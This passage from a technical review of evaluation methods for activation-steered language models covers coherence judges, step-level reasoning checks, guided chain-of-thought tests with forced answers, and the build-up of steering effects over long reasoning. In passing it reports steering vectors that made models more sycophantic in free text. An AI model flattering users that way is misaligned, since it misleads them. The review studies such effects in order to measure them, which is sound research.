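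This is good evidence that careful design avoids much of the damage, since the comparison holds coherence fixed. Avoiding damage may be harder in larger models, because the relevant heads were spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Steering the heads also doesn't always protect other abilities, even though it protects coherence best. When the team strengthened harmful personas, it sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than steering the residual stream did.

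### How far to trust the judge

The judge in these experiments measured something narrower than reasoning coherence. It was instructed not to consider whether an answer was "correct or logical", and under its instructions a completely incorrect answer could still score 100. The fluency judge used by Macocco and colleagues was instructed to ignore relevance and coherence as well.

Izawa and colleagues checked their judge against three people, who agreed with its coherence ratings in 91.7% of comparisons. Each comparison paired an answer that scored above 80 with one that scored between 10 and 30, so the agreement shows that the judge can detect a collapse in coherence, but not that a difference between 75 and 85 is meaningful. The team also noticed that answers with low coherence scores often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for the passionate and humorous personas.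 Some of the drop in scores may therefore reflect the enthusiasm that the steering was meant to produce.

Errors are harder to find in long reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes an attempt to use a strong model as a judge to find the errors in physics derivations from before and after fine-tuning. It failed on chains of thought longer than 10,000 tokens. Reasoning models often try an approach, reject it and start again, and the judge blamed wrong answers on approaches they had already abandoned. Showing the judge one line at a time failed too, because it couldn't tell whether a line was right without the rest of the derivation.

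### What a measure would have to notice

In the earlier question about the train's arrival time, a correct solution gets 15:45, and an incorrect one can follow the same steps but get 15:55. The two texts differ only in that time, so they have the same type-token ratio and the same distinct-n for every n. Suppose a scoring model gives "15:45" a probability of 0.9 and "15:55" a probability of 0.02. The mistake then raises the perplexity of a 30-token solution by about 14%, and that of a 1,000-token solution by 0.4%. Any later steps that build on the wrong time will still get high probabilities.

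Each measure can detect different faults:

| Measure | Garbled text | Off-topic step | False premise | Wrong inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio, distinct-n | Only repetition | No | No | No |
| Perplexity | Unreliably | Weakly, if the scorer sees the question | Weakly, if the scorer sees the question | Weakly, and less in long texts |
| Judge of fluency alone | Yes | No | No | No |
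| Judge of general coherence | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | Not if told to ignore logic |
| Judge of individual steps | Usually | Yes, if asked | Yes, if it sees the question | Usually |
| Calculator or proof checker | Can't read it | Only as an unused step | If it has the given facts | Yes |

The answer for false premises is "sometimes" because Izawa and colleagues give the judge conflicting instructions. They reserve a score of 100 for answers without hallucinations but also tell the judge to ignore correctness. *Filtered Reasoning Score* avoids this conflict by scoring factuality separately and telling the judge to mark down unsupported assumptions and claims that contradict the problem. Even with separate scales, the judge may not score each one well, since Lee and Hockenmaier warn that an evaluator tuned for one criterion may not work for another.

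Fluent text can hide faulty reasoning, as a proof problem in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) shows. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both reached the right conclusion, but two of GPT-3.5's steps relied on information that wasn't in the problem, another contradicted the premises, and the full chain didn't support the answer. An automated theorem prover can find such errors because its result doesn't depend on how the steps read. Nwadike and colleagues recommend checks of this kind wherever possible, such as recalculating the arithmetic, testing a puzzle's constraints, or rerunning the tools that a model called.

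### Scoring the steps of altered models

In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) scored individual reasoning steps before and after fine-tuning. They trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on logic problems with worked solutions. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each step followed from its premises and made only one inference, and a simple rule checked whether any later step used that step's conclusion. The table compares models that saw a few examples in the prompt with models trained on solutions in plain English. Accuracy is for FLD, a synthetic logic benchmark, and the other columns give the share of solutions in which every step passed.

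| | Correct answer | All steps valid | All steps used later | All steps a single inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, examples in prompt | 41.0% | 4.5% | 17.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 67.5% | 40.9% | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen, examples in prompt | 53.2% | 10.1% | 35.1% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 71.0% | 27.6% | 5.4% | 8.5% |

After training, the models' answers were more accurate and their steps were more often valid, but far more solutions contained steps that didn't help reach the answer. Neither accuracy nor a single quality score would have shown both changes. Part of the gain in validity may have come from the models learning the strict format that the scoring required.

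Requiring every step to pass is also a strict standard. If each step is valid 90% of the time, only 35% of ten-step solutions are valid throughout. The judge's own errors also accumulate. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with human checks on over 98% of 200 steps, but a judge with 98% accuracy would misjudge at least one step in about 18% of ten-step solutions. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes PRMBench, a benchmark that tests whether a judge can find redundant steps, invalid steps and missing conditions. Running a judge on such a test first would show which errors it tends to miss.

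The closest equivalent for steering, *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (Fang, Thai and Lei, 2026), does not check the reasoning steps. It looks for directions in which a model's activations on a plain-language proof vary together with those on the same proof in symbols. Amplifying these directions while the model reasoned raised accuracy on logic problems by 1.6 to 11 points across five models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Random directions gave no consistent gain and often lowered accuracy, so the effect of steering on reasoning depends on the direction used.

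On one benchmark, steering made Llama 3.1 8B use "think", "know" and "assume" 16.7% less and logical connectives such as "since" and "so" 4.8% more. Solutions that had been wrong without steering became about ten steps shorter on average. Better reasoning might produce these changes, but a model can also write "so" before a conclusion that doesn't follow. Fang and colleagues list scoring intermediate steps as future work.

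These studies changed models to improve their logic, so they don't show what happens to individual reasoning steps when a developer makes a model warmer, funnier or more honest and expects its reasoning to stay the same. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* gives one reason not to judge this by fluency. Perplexity stayed close to normal at the steering strengths that worked best, about 0.4 to 0.6, and got clearly worse only from 0.8. Yet steering sharply lowered accuracy on factual subjects, while formal logic often held up better. Different abilities can fail at different rates, and perplexity doesn't show which ones are damaged.

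### Rejecting a setting and clearing one

Quick measures are enough to reject a bad setting. If a steered model repeats itself far more than the unsteered one at the same length and on the same questions, or if a judge's coherence rating falls sharply, there is no need to examine its logic. A large fall on MMLU is also a reason to reject. A sudden change in perplexity is only a reason to read some of the text, because an unusual style can raise perplexity and repetition can lower it.

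Passing all of these tests doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. In the Auto Steer experiments, even judged coherence correlated only about 0.3 with accuracy, and a model can lose the ability to do arithmetic while its other benchmark scores hold up. To show that a setting leaves reasoning intact, an evaluator has to check the steps and final answers that the altered model generates itself, on problems where a program or a tested judge can find the mistakes, and compare them with the original model's on the same problems. The result applies only to that kind of problem, at that length and steering strength. The sample also has to be large, because finding no errors in 300 chains of thought shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1% contain one.

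## Guided chain-of-thought tests, which let the model think and then force an answer

In a guided chain-of-thought test, the altered model thinks for a fixed number of tokens and then has to answer. The evaluator scores only the answer, because checking every step of several hundred chains of thought takes too long to repeat for each steering strength a developer wants to try. Researchers disagree about how much the model must write before its answer counts. The guided test is a compromise between teacher-forced scoring, where the model writes nothing, and free generation, where it writes until it stops and the evaluator works out which answer it chose.

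### Reading one token or a whole reply

Teacher-forced scoring is far faster than letting the model think first. In *ThinkJev*, Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) built a system that decides when a model needs to think before choosing from a fixed list of options. Once Qwen3.5-4B had processed a question, reading its answer directly took 53 milliseconds on one GPU, while letting it think first took a median of 30 seconds. At 30 seconds per response, testing 1,360 questions with eight prompts each would take about 90 hours without batching.

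The main arguments against relying on multiple-choice tests date from 2024. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argued that evaluations should test steering in open-ended writing, take account of the probabilities the model assigns to the text, allow comparison between behaviours and include a baseline. Their example was a vector meant to make Llama 2 7B Chat accept correction. When they asked the steered model to authorise a more formal tone, with "yes" and "no" as lettered options, it chose yes. Without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

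Their own test, though, attached replies written by GPT-4 to 50 open-ended prompts and compared the probabilities that the steered and unsteered models gave those replies. The models wrote nothing themselves, so this is still teacher-forced scoring, with longer and more natural answers.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often, in unsteered models, the answer letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the choice in the full reply. On MMLU, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B Chat, 13.2% for the 70B version and 9.0% for Mixtral. Some replies began with a word such as "Sure", and others refused to answer. On opinion questions, a prompt that illustrated the format with "Answer: C" led the 70B model's first token to favour C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

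These models date from 2023. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, still found written answers more robust than first tokens. But later work showed that part of the mismatch was a formatting problem. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) found that starting the model's reply with words such as "my answer is:" often helps. On MMLU, this raised the share of questions on which Llama 3.1 8B's most likely next token was a valid letter from 9.5% to 99.3%. For Phi-4, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%.

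Even with a fixed opening, a steering vector may push the model towards an answer's label instead of its meaning, a problem specific to steering. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then changed the labels so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. Steering still raised the log-probability margin between the original letters by 3.00, but it lowered the margin between the intended meanings by 0.33. On another dataset, the vectors followed the meaning. Evaluators can't tell which has happened unless they swap the labels.

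Gao and colleagues also retested the published vectors for Llama 2. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice questions and no clear effect on free text. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but made free-text replies more sycophantic. Raj found a similar split. In free text, a judge's sycophancy score rose from 1.35 out of 4 under negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. The hallucination score was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction.

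Free text isn't a perfect reference either, since the evaluator usually needs another model to interpret it. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces nonsense, which a judge model may mistake for the target behaviour, such as hallucination.

### The guided method

Michael J. Clark, whose Steering F1 scores for AntiPaSTO came from forced choices without reasoning, published a compromise in April 2026 under a pseudonym, as wassname, in *Guided CoT Evaluation*. The original version works as follows:

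1. Format the question with the model's own chat template, so that the prompt ends just after the opening thinking tag.
2. Let the altered model write 32 tokens of reasoning. It uses greedy decoding, which means that it always takes the most likely token, so a repeated run should give the same text.
3. Append a fixed ending of 13 tokens, made up of the sentence "I should answer now.", the closing thinking tag and the words "My choice:".
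4. Run the whole sequence through the model once and read the next-token probabilities at the final position.
5. Add up the probabilities of all the spellings of "Yes", do the same for "No", and take the difference of the logs.

In symbols, if Y and N are the sets of tokens that spell each answer,

answer log-ratio = log Σ p(y) − log Σ p(n),

answer mass = Σ p(y) + Σ p(n),

where the sums run over all y in Y and all n in N.

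The last step adds up the probabilities of different spellings because a tokenizer may have separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space before it. More generally, different strings with the same meaning, such as "computer" and "PC", take probability from one another, as Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described in *Surface Form Competition*. Suppose the three spellings have probabilities of 0.35, 0.05 and 0.20, and "No" has 0.30. Counting only the first spelling gives a log-ratio of 0.15, while counting all three gives 0.69.

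The test adds a fixed ending because the model might never finish thinking by itself. wassname added the sentence before the tag because models handled a bare tag less smoothly.

The May 2026 version includes working code. It allows 128 tokens of thinking and asks for a "choice" of true or false in JSON, a data format models have seen often. If the model finishes thinking within the budget, the code skips the sentence about answering now. If the model has also begun the JSON, the code reads the probabilities at that point. It records the answer mass and, when the mass is below 0.5, prints the three most likely tokens so the evaluator can see what the model was about to write instead.

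The code also computes the share of 4-grams in the thinking that are distinct (distinct-4). For ten copies of the earlier sentence about a carrot, this share is 10 out of 97, or 0.10. The code returns no value for texts under 32 words, so it would almost never have returned one with the original 32-token budget.

Anyone reusing the code should check two details. It always adds an opening thinking tag, but some chat templates already supply one, and the April notes warn against adding a second. It also takes the last token of each spelling, which is correct only if the tokenizer keeps the word as a single token.

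A variant posted in May lets the model reason for up to 256 tokens, then interrupts it with a user message asking "True or false?" The evaluator starts the model's reply with the opening of a JSON answer. This method adds no text to the model's reasoning, which may matter because, as *steering models by editing their chain of thought* points out, a model might ignore inserted text that is clearly not its own.

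### Reading the log-ratio and the answer mass together

The log-ratio can rise because the model favours one answer more strongly, or because it is giving up on both answers at different rates. Suppose one question gives these results at a moderate and a strong steering strength:

| | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| P(Yes) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| P(No) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Answer mass | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Answer log-ratio | 0.69 | 1.39 |
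| "Yes" as a share of the two | 67% | 80% |

Strong steering has twice the effect when measured by the log-ratio. But the model now puts three-quarters of its probability on tokens that are neither answer, so it is increasingly failing to answer in the required form. Scores based only on the two permitted answers, like Raj's, cannot show this.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give a rule for when the missing probability could matter. It can't change which answer is ahead if

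1 − answer mass < P(top answer) − P(second answer).

At the moderate strength, 0.10 of the probability is missing and the gap is 0.30, so "Yes" stays ahead even if all the missing probability belonged to "No". Depending on how the missing probability is split between the two answers, the log-ratio would lie between 0.41 and 0.85. At the strong setting, 0.75 is missing and the gap is 0.15. The log-ratio could be anywhere from −1.39 to 2.94, so the result doesn't establish which answer is more likely. Comparing the missing probability with the gap is more informative than the cutoff of 0.5 that wassname suggests without deriving, because it accounts for how close the two answers are.

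A milder form of the problem appeared in the experiments by Pres and colleagues. A vector meant to make the model short-sighted lowered the likelihood of prepared short-sighted replies, but it lowered the likelihood of far-sighted replies more, so the vector would have looked successful if judged by the ratio of the two.

Low answer mass can come from a mistake in the test rather than damage from steering. The evaluator may have left out a spelling of an answer, or entered the closing tag as ordinary text instead of the special token the model uses. Running the test on the original model first will reveal such mistakes. High answer mass doesn't show that the reasoning was good. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the options in the prompt greatly increased the mass but made some models less accurate.

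The log-ratio also doesn't show whether steering changed the reasoning. In the May code, the intervention stays on during the final pass, so it can push the answer directly. Suppose the log-ratio is 0.2 with no steering and 1.2 with steering throughout. The evaluator can take the original model's reasoning and turn steering on only for the final pass. If that already gives 1.1, the change in the written reasoning added very little. (Lobo and colleagues cut chains of thought short for a related purpose.)

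### How much thinking fits into 128 tokens?

Thirty-two tokens may not be enough for the model to start reasoning. In the note's example, the model uses them to write the heading "Thinking Process" and restate the request. wassname recommends 64 or 128 tokens if the results look the same as teacher-forced ones, but results at 128 tokens can also be misleading.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, studied how thinking changes what unaltered models take everyday words to mean. Most people who hear "Some boys play" assume that not all of them do, although the sentence would still be true if they all did. The team stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at several budgets and compared its answers with those it gave with thinking switched off. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model took "some" to mean "not all" and "or" to mean "not both":

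| Thinking allowed | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| Until the model stops | −28.2 | −36.4 |

Full thinking makes the model read "some" more literally, but a test that stops the thinking at 128 tokens would suggest that thinking makes it read the word much less literally. The model typically started with the everyday meaning and switched to the strict logical one after that cutoff.

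An intervention could produce a false effect in the same way. If steering makes a model write more concisely, its first 128 tokens will cover more of the argument than the original model's. The two log-ratios may then differ only because the models have reached different stages of the argument, even if both would eventually give the same answer.

Short budgets may also be a problem for questions that need several steps. Ding and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B got 52.3% of multi-step decisions, such as date arithmetic, right when it answered directly and 87.5% right after thinking for up to 4,096 tokens. Across their whole test set, stopping each thought as soon as the model seemed confident lowered accuracy by only about one point. But this still used 72% of the thinking tokens, so cutting every thought at 32 or 128 tokens would probably lose much of the benefit.

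### What the forced ending does

With small models, some limit on thinking is unavoidable. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B often never finished thinking, and scored near zero on benchmarks as a result. But the limit used in that report was 32,000 tokens, a thousand times the April budget.

A model sometimes keeps reasoning after its thinking has been closed for it. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the closing tag partway through a chain of thought and let four models continue. Sometimes a model went on reasoning where its answer should have been, and later wrote a second closing tag. Depending on how the team chose the stopping point, this happened in 23% or 34% of cases for QwQ-32B, 16% or 28% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and under 3% for Qwen3-14B. On a set of maths problems,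 the DeepSeek model never did this when it closed its own thinking, but did so about 40% of the time when the cut removed over 90% of its reasoning. A guided test removes over 90% of any chain that would have run past 1,280 tokens.

In a guided test, the model can't go back to reasoning because the evaluator has already begun the answer for it. The probabilities may therefore reflect a guess the model would have revised. When Koh and colleagues made the DeepSeek model pay more attention to the inserted tag, it resumed reasoning far less often. But on the 99 maths problems where it had resumed reasoning before the change, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, so some of the extra reasoning had been useful.

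Answer mass is a weak warning sign of this, because the opening words of the answer are chosen to make a valid answer likely. Cappelletti and colleagues showed that these words can do so even when the model would otherwise have written something else.

The wording of the ending may matter less than the timing. At 1,024 tokens, Kou and colleagues compared Qwen's own stopping phrase, which mentions limited time, with a bare closing tag. The effect on "some" was −21.8 points with the phrase and −24.4 with the tag. The wording could matter more after 32 tokens, when the model has little reasoning of its own to go on.

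Even an empty thought can affect the answer. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tested models on decisions about images and video, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate when given an empty thought than with thinking switched off. An evaluator should therefore compare the altered model with the original under exactly the same ending, not with a published score or the original in its non-thinking mode.

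### Greedy thinking

Qwen's documentation for Qwen3 advises against greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can lower performance and cause endless repetition. A guided test that uses greedy decoding on such a model may therefore count repetition as an effect of steering when the decoding caused it. Comparing the steered model with the original helps only partly, since steering and greedy decoding might together cause loops that neither would cause alone.

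Greedy decoding also produces only one of the many continuations that ordinary users would see. Pres and colleagues asked a model steered towards short-sightedness whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year, and started its reply with "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". Greedy decoding continued with "latter", the farsighted choice, which made it look as if steering had failed. But "latter" had a probability of only 0.39, while "immediate", "shorter" and "short" had a combined probability of 0.55, so random sampling would have given a short-sighted answer more often.

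In the guided test, a small push can change one early word and, through it, the rest of the reasoning. wassname reports that guided log-ratios usually have the same sign as teacher-forced ones and a similar size, but vary more, and considers the extra variation informative. Some of it may only reflect which chain of thought the model happened to sample. In an earlier forum post, *How do LLM answer change along a reasoning trajectory?*, wassname sampled three chains of thought about one dilemma and read the model's answer every five tokens. The answers differed somewhat between samples even with the steering unchanged, though wassname later judged the graphs too unclear to keep online.

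A test that uses sampling can be repeated if its random seeds are fixed. Ding and colleagues use Qwen's recommended sampling settings and derive each question's seed from its ID.

When the model produces several thoughts per question, the evaluator should average the probabilities before taking logs. Suppose one thought leads to "Yes" with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.30, and "No" otherwise. A user who sees one of these thoughts at random gets "Yes" 64.5% of the time, which corresponds to a log-ratio of 0.60. Averaging the two log-ratios instead gives 1.87, which corresponds to 87%, because the confident thought pulls the average up.

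### Does the short test track a full evaluation?

In a comment on the note, wassname wrote that the test "seems to correlate well with a full eval" and served as a quick proxy during development, but gave no data. If guided scores closely follow teacher-forced ones, as the note also reports, both tests may miss the same failures. Guided scores could match both teacher-forced scores and full evals if full reasoning rarely changed the answers in those projects, but then we can't infer much from the results about questions where reasoning matters.

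Ding and colleagues' method would make this easy to check. They sample one complete thought, cut it after 0, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, add the same ending to each piece and read the probabilities of the options. With the same random seed, the model would have written the same opening under a shorter budget, so one long run gives both the full result and the answer the model would have given at each shorter budget.

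The evaluator would add a cut at 32 tokens and test the original model and five altered versions:

- the model with a steering vector at a weak setting
- the same vector at a strong setting
- the same vector reversed
- a random vector of the same length
- a LoRA adapter trained for the same behaviour

Half of the 400 questions would need several steps and have a known answer, and the other half would be dilemmas that involve the steered trait. With four thoughts per question, the test would need 9,600 complete thoughts, which would take Qwen3.5-4B about 80 hours at the speed given above, without batching. The reference would be the answers the model writes when it finishes thinking on its own. A separate run with greedy decoding would test the method exactly as published.

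The evaluator must compare changes from the original model instead of raw log-ratios. Suppose four questions have log-ratios of −3, −1, 1 and 3 without steering, in both the short test and the full evaluation. Steering lowers all four by 0.5 in the full evaluation but raises them by 0.5 in the short test. The two sets of steered scores still correlate perfectly, because the questions differ so much from one another, even though the short test gets the direction of the effect wrong on every question. A short test could therefore correlate strongly with a full evaluation and still be useless for judging steering.

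The most useful result would be how often a setting passes the short test but proves harmful under full reasoning. Five altered versions are too few to estimate that rate, so a good result would justify a larger run with more vectors and strengths. The data would also show the shortest budget that works. The evaluator should choose that budget on half of the questions and confirm it on the rest, because results on the questions used to pick the best of several budgets will overstate how well it works.

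### A procedure

The following procedure keeps the basic method and changes the parts that look weakest:

1. Write a few hundred questions with two possible answers, including some that need several steps and have a known answer. Make a second version of each with the answers reversed, so that a vector that merely favours the word "Yes" shows no net effect.
2. List the spellings of each answer and check that each is a single token. Read one full prompt as the model receives it, and look for a doubled thinking tag.
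3. Test the original model. If its answer mass is well below 1, fix the format before going on.
4. Turn on the intervention and sample four thoughts per question, with the developer's recommended settings and fixed seeds. Allow 1,024 tokens if possible.
5. Cut each thought at 0, 32, 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens, add the same ending and read the two answer probabilities. If the model closed its own thinking before the cut, leave out the sentence about answering now.
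6. Average the probabilities over the four thoughts. Then compute the log-ratio and answer mass, and subtract the original model's results for the same question and cut.
7. Count the questions on which the missing probability is larger than the gap between the answers, and report that number. Dropping these questions without saying so would leave only those on which the model still works.
8. Resample the questions to get a confidence interval, keeping both versions of a question together.
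9. Read about twenty thoughts from each setting that looks acceptable. For the settings that remain, let the model finish its thinking on some of the questions and check that the effect keeps its sign.

The questions with known answers allow the evaluator to separate damage to reasoning from a change in preference. If accuracy without thinking stays the same but thinking no longer raises it as much as in the original model, the intervention has probably disturbed the reasoning. These are the most likely explanations for other patterns:

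| Result, compared with the original model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio shifts and answer mass stays high | A real change in the answer at that budget |
| Log-ratio shifts and answer mass falls | The model is ceasing to answer in the required form |
| Log-ratio shifts by the same amount at every cut | The intervention mostly pushes the answer directly |
| The shift changes sign as the cut moves later | The short budgets catch the model before it has settled |
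| The shift reverses when the answers are reversed | The vector follows the label and not the meaning |
| Share of distinct 4-grams falls | The model is repeating itself, so read the thinking |

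## Whether a longer chain of thought repairs the disturbance or adds to it

A guided test stops the model after at most about a thousand tokens, while a reasoning model can write tens of thousands. In an output that long, a steering vector might do much more or much less harm than we would expect from the short test.

One prediction is that errors build up as the chain gets longer. A vector applied at every token pushes each new token and leaves bad steps in the text. It also alters values in the attention cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens that the model uses to compute every later token.

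The other prediction is that the model recovers. It can read a bad step in its earlier text, and if it was trained to check its work, it may reject that step and start again, even with the steering still on.

The effect of a longer chain depends heavily on how often the model recovers. If steering has a 2% chance of throwing the model off course at each step and the model never recovers, 36% of chains are still on course after 50 steps and only 2% after 200. If the model instead has a 10% chance of correcting itself at each step it spends off course, the share of chains on course settles at 0.10/(0.02 + 0.10), or 83%, and additional steps don't lower it further.

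### Every token, the prompt or the first few

Contrastive Activation Addition steers the model at every token after the user's prompt. Other methods steer only at the prompt, its last token, or the first few tokens of the reply. After that, the steering affects later tokens only through the key-value cache and the text already generated.

The same coefficient means very different things under these schemes. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used these maximum strengths on a Gemma and a Llama model:

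| Tokens steered | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The experimenters chose these limits and did not measure where the model breaks down. Still, they set a far lower limit for steering the whole prompt than for steering the whole output, which we would not expect if the main danger were the disturbance building up as the model writes. Steering every prompt token may damage the model's only record of the question.

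*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that a written instruction also shifts a model's activations by very different amounts at different token positions. In some layers, the instruction caused almost no direct shift except at the first few tokens of the question.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested how brief a push can be. They steered only the last prompt token, or a five-token span starting there, and compared this with steering throughout. Their theory gives the strength that a push at one token j needs to imitate a push of strength λ at many tokens:

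β = λ · (Σ aᵢ) / aⱼ,

where aᵢ is the attention weight on token i and the sum covers all the tokens in the longer intervention. If 128 tokens receive equal attention, a push of 0.1 at each corresponds to a push of 12.8 at one of them. The formula is for a single attention head with everything else held fixed, so it doesn't guarantee the same behaviour.

The experiments covered four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and tested steering for safety, sentiment, politeness and two answer formats. Brief steering often kept much of the effect of full steering and preserved more accuracy on general or mathematical questions, though full steering sometimes gave stronger control.

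The formatting tests are the most relevant to long reasoning. The model had to solve a maths problem and then write its answer either in a box or in plain text. The steering ended before most of the reasoning began, yet it still affected the format of the answer. Zhu and Zhu couldn't tell whether the cache or the text had carried the effect. Choosing a format is also a single decision, whereas a trait such as honesty may have to show in many steps of the reasoning.

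Several other results favour early steering. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), which steered verb tense, late or prolonged steering could change the topic or make the text degenerate. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes steering that starts strong and fades, to avoid the problems of constant steering in multi-step reasoning. *A Coin Flip Per Token* instead steers each token with a fixed probability, which also reduces the number of steered tokens but spreads them over the whole text.

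### Looking for build-up directly

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, checked whether the effects of repeatedly adding a steering vector accumulate over a long answer. The vector discourages a reasoning model from re-checking its work. To build it, Vitenko trained one network to describe activations in words and another to turn descriptions back into activations. He then edited descriptions that predicted a doubt so that they predicted the next step of the solution, and averaged the resulting differences in activations. VERS adds the vector only at paragraph breaks in the model's thinking. On Qwen3-1.7B, the added vector was as large as the activation.

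The effect of steering stayed constant throughout the answer. Without steering, 39–47% of paragraphs after the fifth began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait". With steering, at most 0.5% did, up to the 50th paragraph, and repetition fell as the answer went on.

Vitenko then isolated the effect of the cache. He fed 789 steered answers through the model twice, once with steering and once without. For tokens right after a steered break, the probability changed by a median factor of 793. For all other tokens, the median factor was 1.00, and 99.1% of the probabilities changed by less than 20%.

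So the cache carried little of the disturbance. But the answers averaged about 2,400 tokens, and about 22 tokens in each still changed by more than 20% through the cache alone. One of those could be a digit. Both runs also read the same steered text, so the test can't detect errors that spread through the text.

A control with random vectors addresses that gap better. Vitenko added three random vectors, one at a time, with the same strength and at the same places. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 0 to 0.35 percentage points, and answers became 5–8% longer. The vectors were large and added often, and the answers ran to nearly 6,000 tokens, so accuracy should have fallen if disturbances of any kind tended to grow.

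This result applies to sparse steering, since paragraph breaks made up only about 3–5% of tokens. Vitenko cites other work in which editing every token made a model incoherent after a few turns. Herbster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ten-turn conversations, where repetition rose steadily when they steered with a fixed coefficient but not when they steered only misaligned tokens.

### How often models correct themselves

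*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that a model can sometimes recover while it is still being steered. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering every generated token towards something unrelated, such as body positions. They set the strength of each steering vector so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. They then used a judge model to find explicit restarts ("wait, that's not right") and score the attempts before and after them.

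Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and ended with a better attempt in 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters successfully corrected themselves in less than 1% of responses. None of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering, so steering caused the restarts. The method doesn't count silent recoveries. The study also included only one large model, so size may not explain the difference.

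Corrections were most common at strengths slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker pushes left little to correct, and stronger ones produced repetition.

The team also gave the off-topic openings to the unsteered 70B model as if it had written them itself:

| Llama 3.3 70B continuing off-topic text | Restarts | Restarts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Steering off | 7.0–13.5% | about 95% |
| Steering on | 2–3% | about 50% |

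The model can detect errors in its chain of thought by reading the text, without any special awareness of its own activations. It can then restart and correct some of them, but steering at every token makes it both less likely to restart and less likely to succeed when it does.

Another experiment tested whether recovery lasts, using 447 responses in which the model had corrected itself. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening and 30.4 after an on-topic opening written without steering. The model's own text after its correction scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery. Some of the rest may be a selection effect, because only the corrected responses were selected for successful correction, not the comparison texts.

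Telling the 70B model to get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised restarts to 31.7% and successful corrections to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on examples of self-correction helped less, because the model restarted more often but the same share of its restarts succeeded. Frequent use of "wait" in a chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that the model is repairing the disturbance.

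None of these five models was trained for long reasoning. Reasoning models routinely re-check their work, and some of that checking is useful. In another of Vitenko's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B was made to stop thinking and write its answer once four trial answers in a row agreed. This lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points compared with letting it continue, so the later thinking was correcting some errors, though steering hadn't caused them.

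A vector that suppresses checking might therefore leave the model unable to recover. Vitenko's vector didn't measurably lower scores on the easiest problems in MATH-500, but it lowered them by 8.2 points on the hardest. On competition problems, scores fell by 7.0 points on the 1.7B model, 3.2 on an 8B, 5.4 on a 30B and 5.6 on a 235B. He cautions that his tests don't separate lost checks from other effects of steering. Lost checks are the more likely explanation, at least on MATH-500, because the random vectors did no harm there, while his vector lowered the overall score by 3.05 points.

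### Loops, length and accuracy at higher strengths

Steering too strongly makes reasoning models loop, including large ones. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model worked acceptably at Vitenko's chosen strength of 1.5, but at 2 it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens in 39% of attempts on competition problems. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) sets the strength by checking for repetition. It starts at 15 for each validation problem, lowers the strength in steps of one until the repetition stops, and then averages the resulting strengths.

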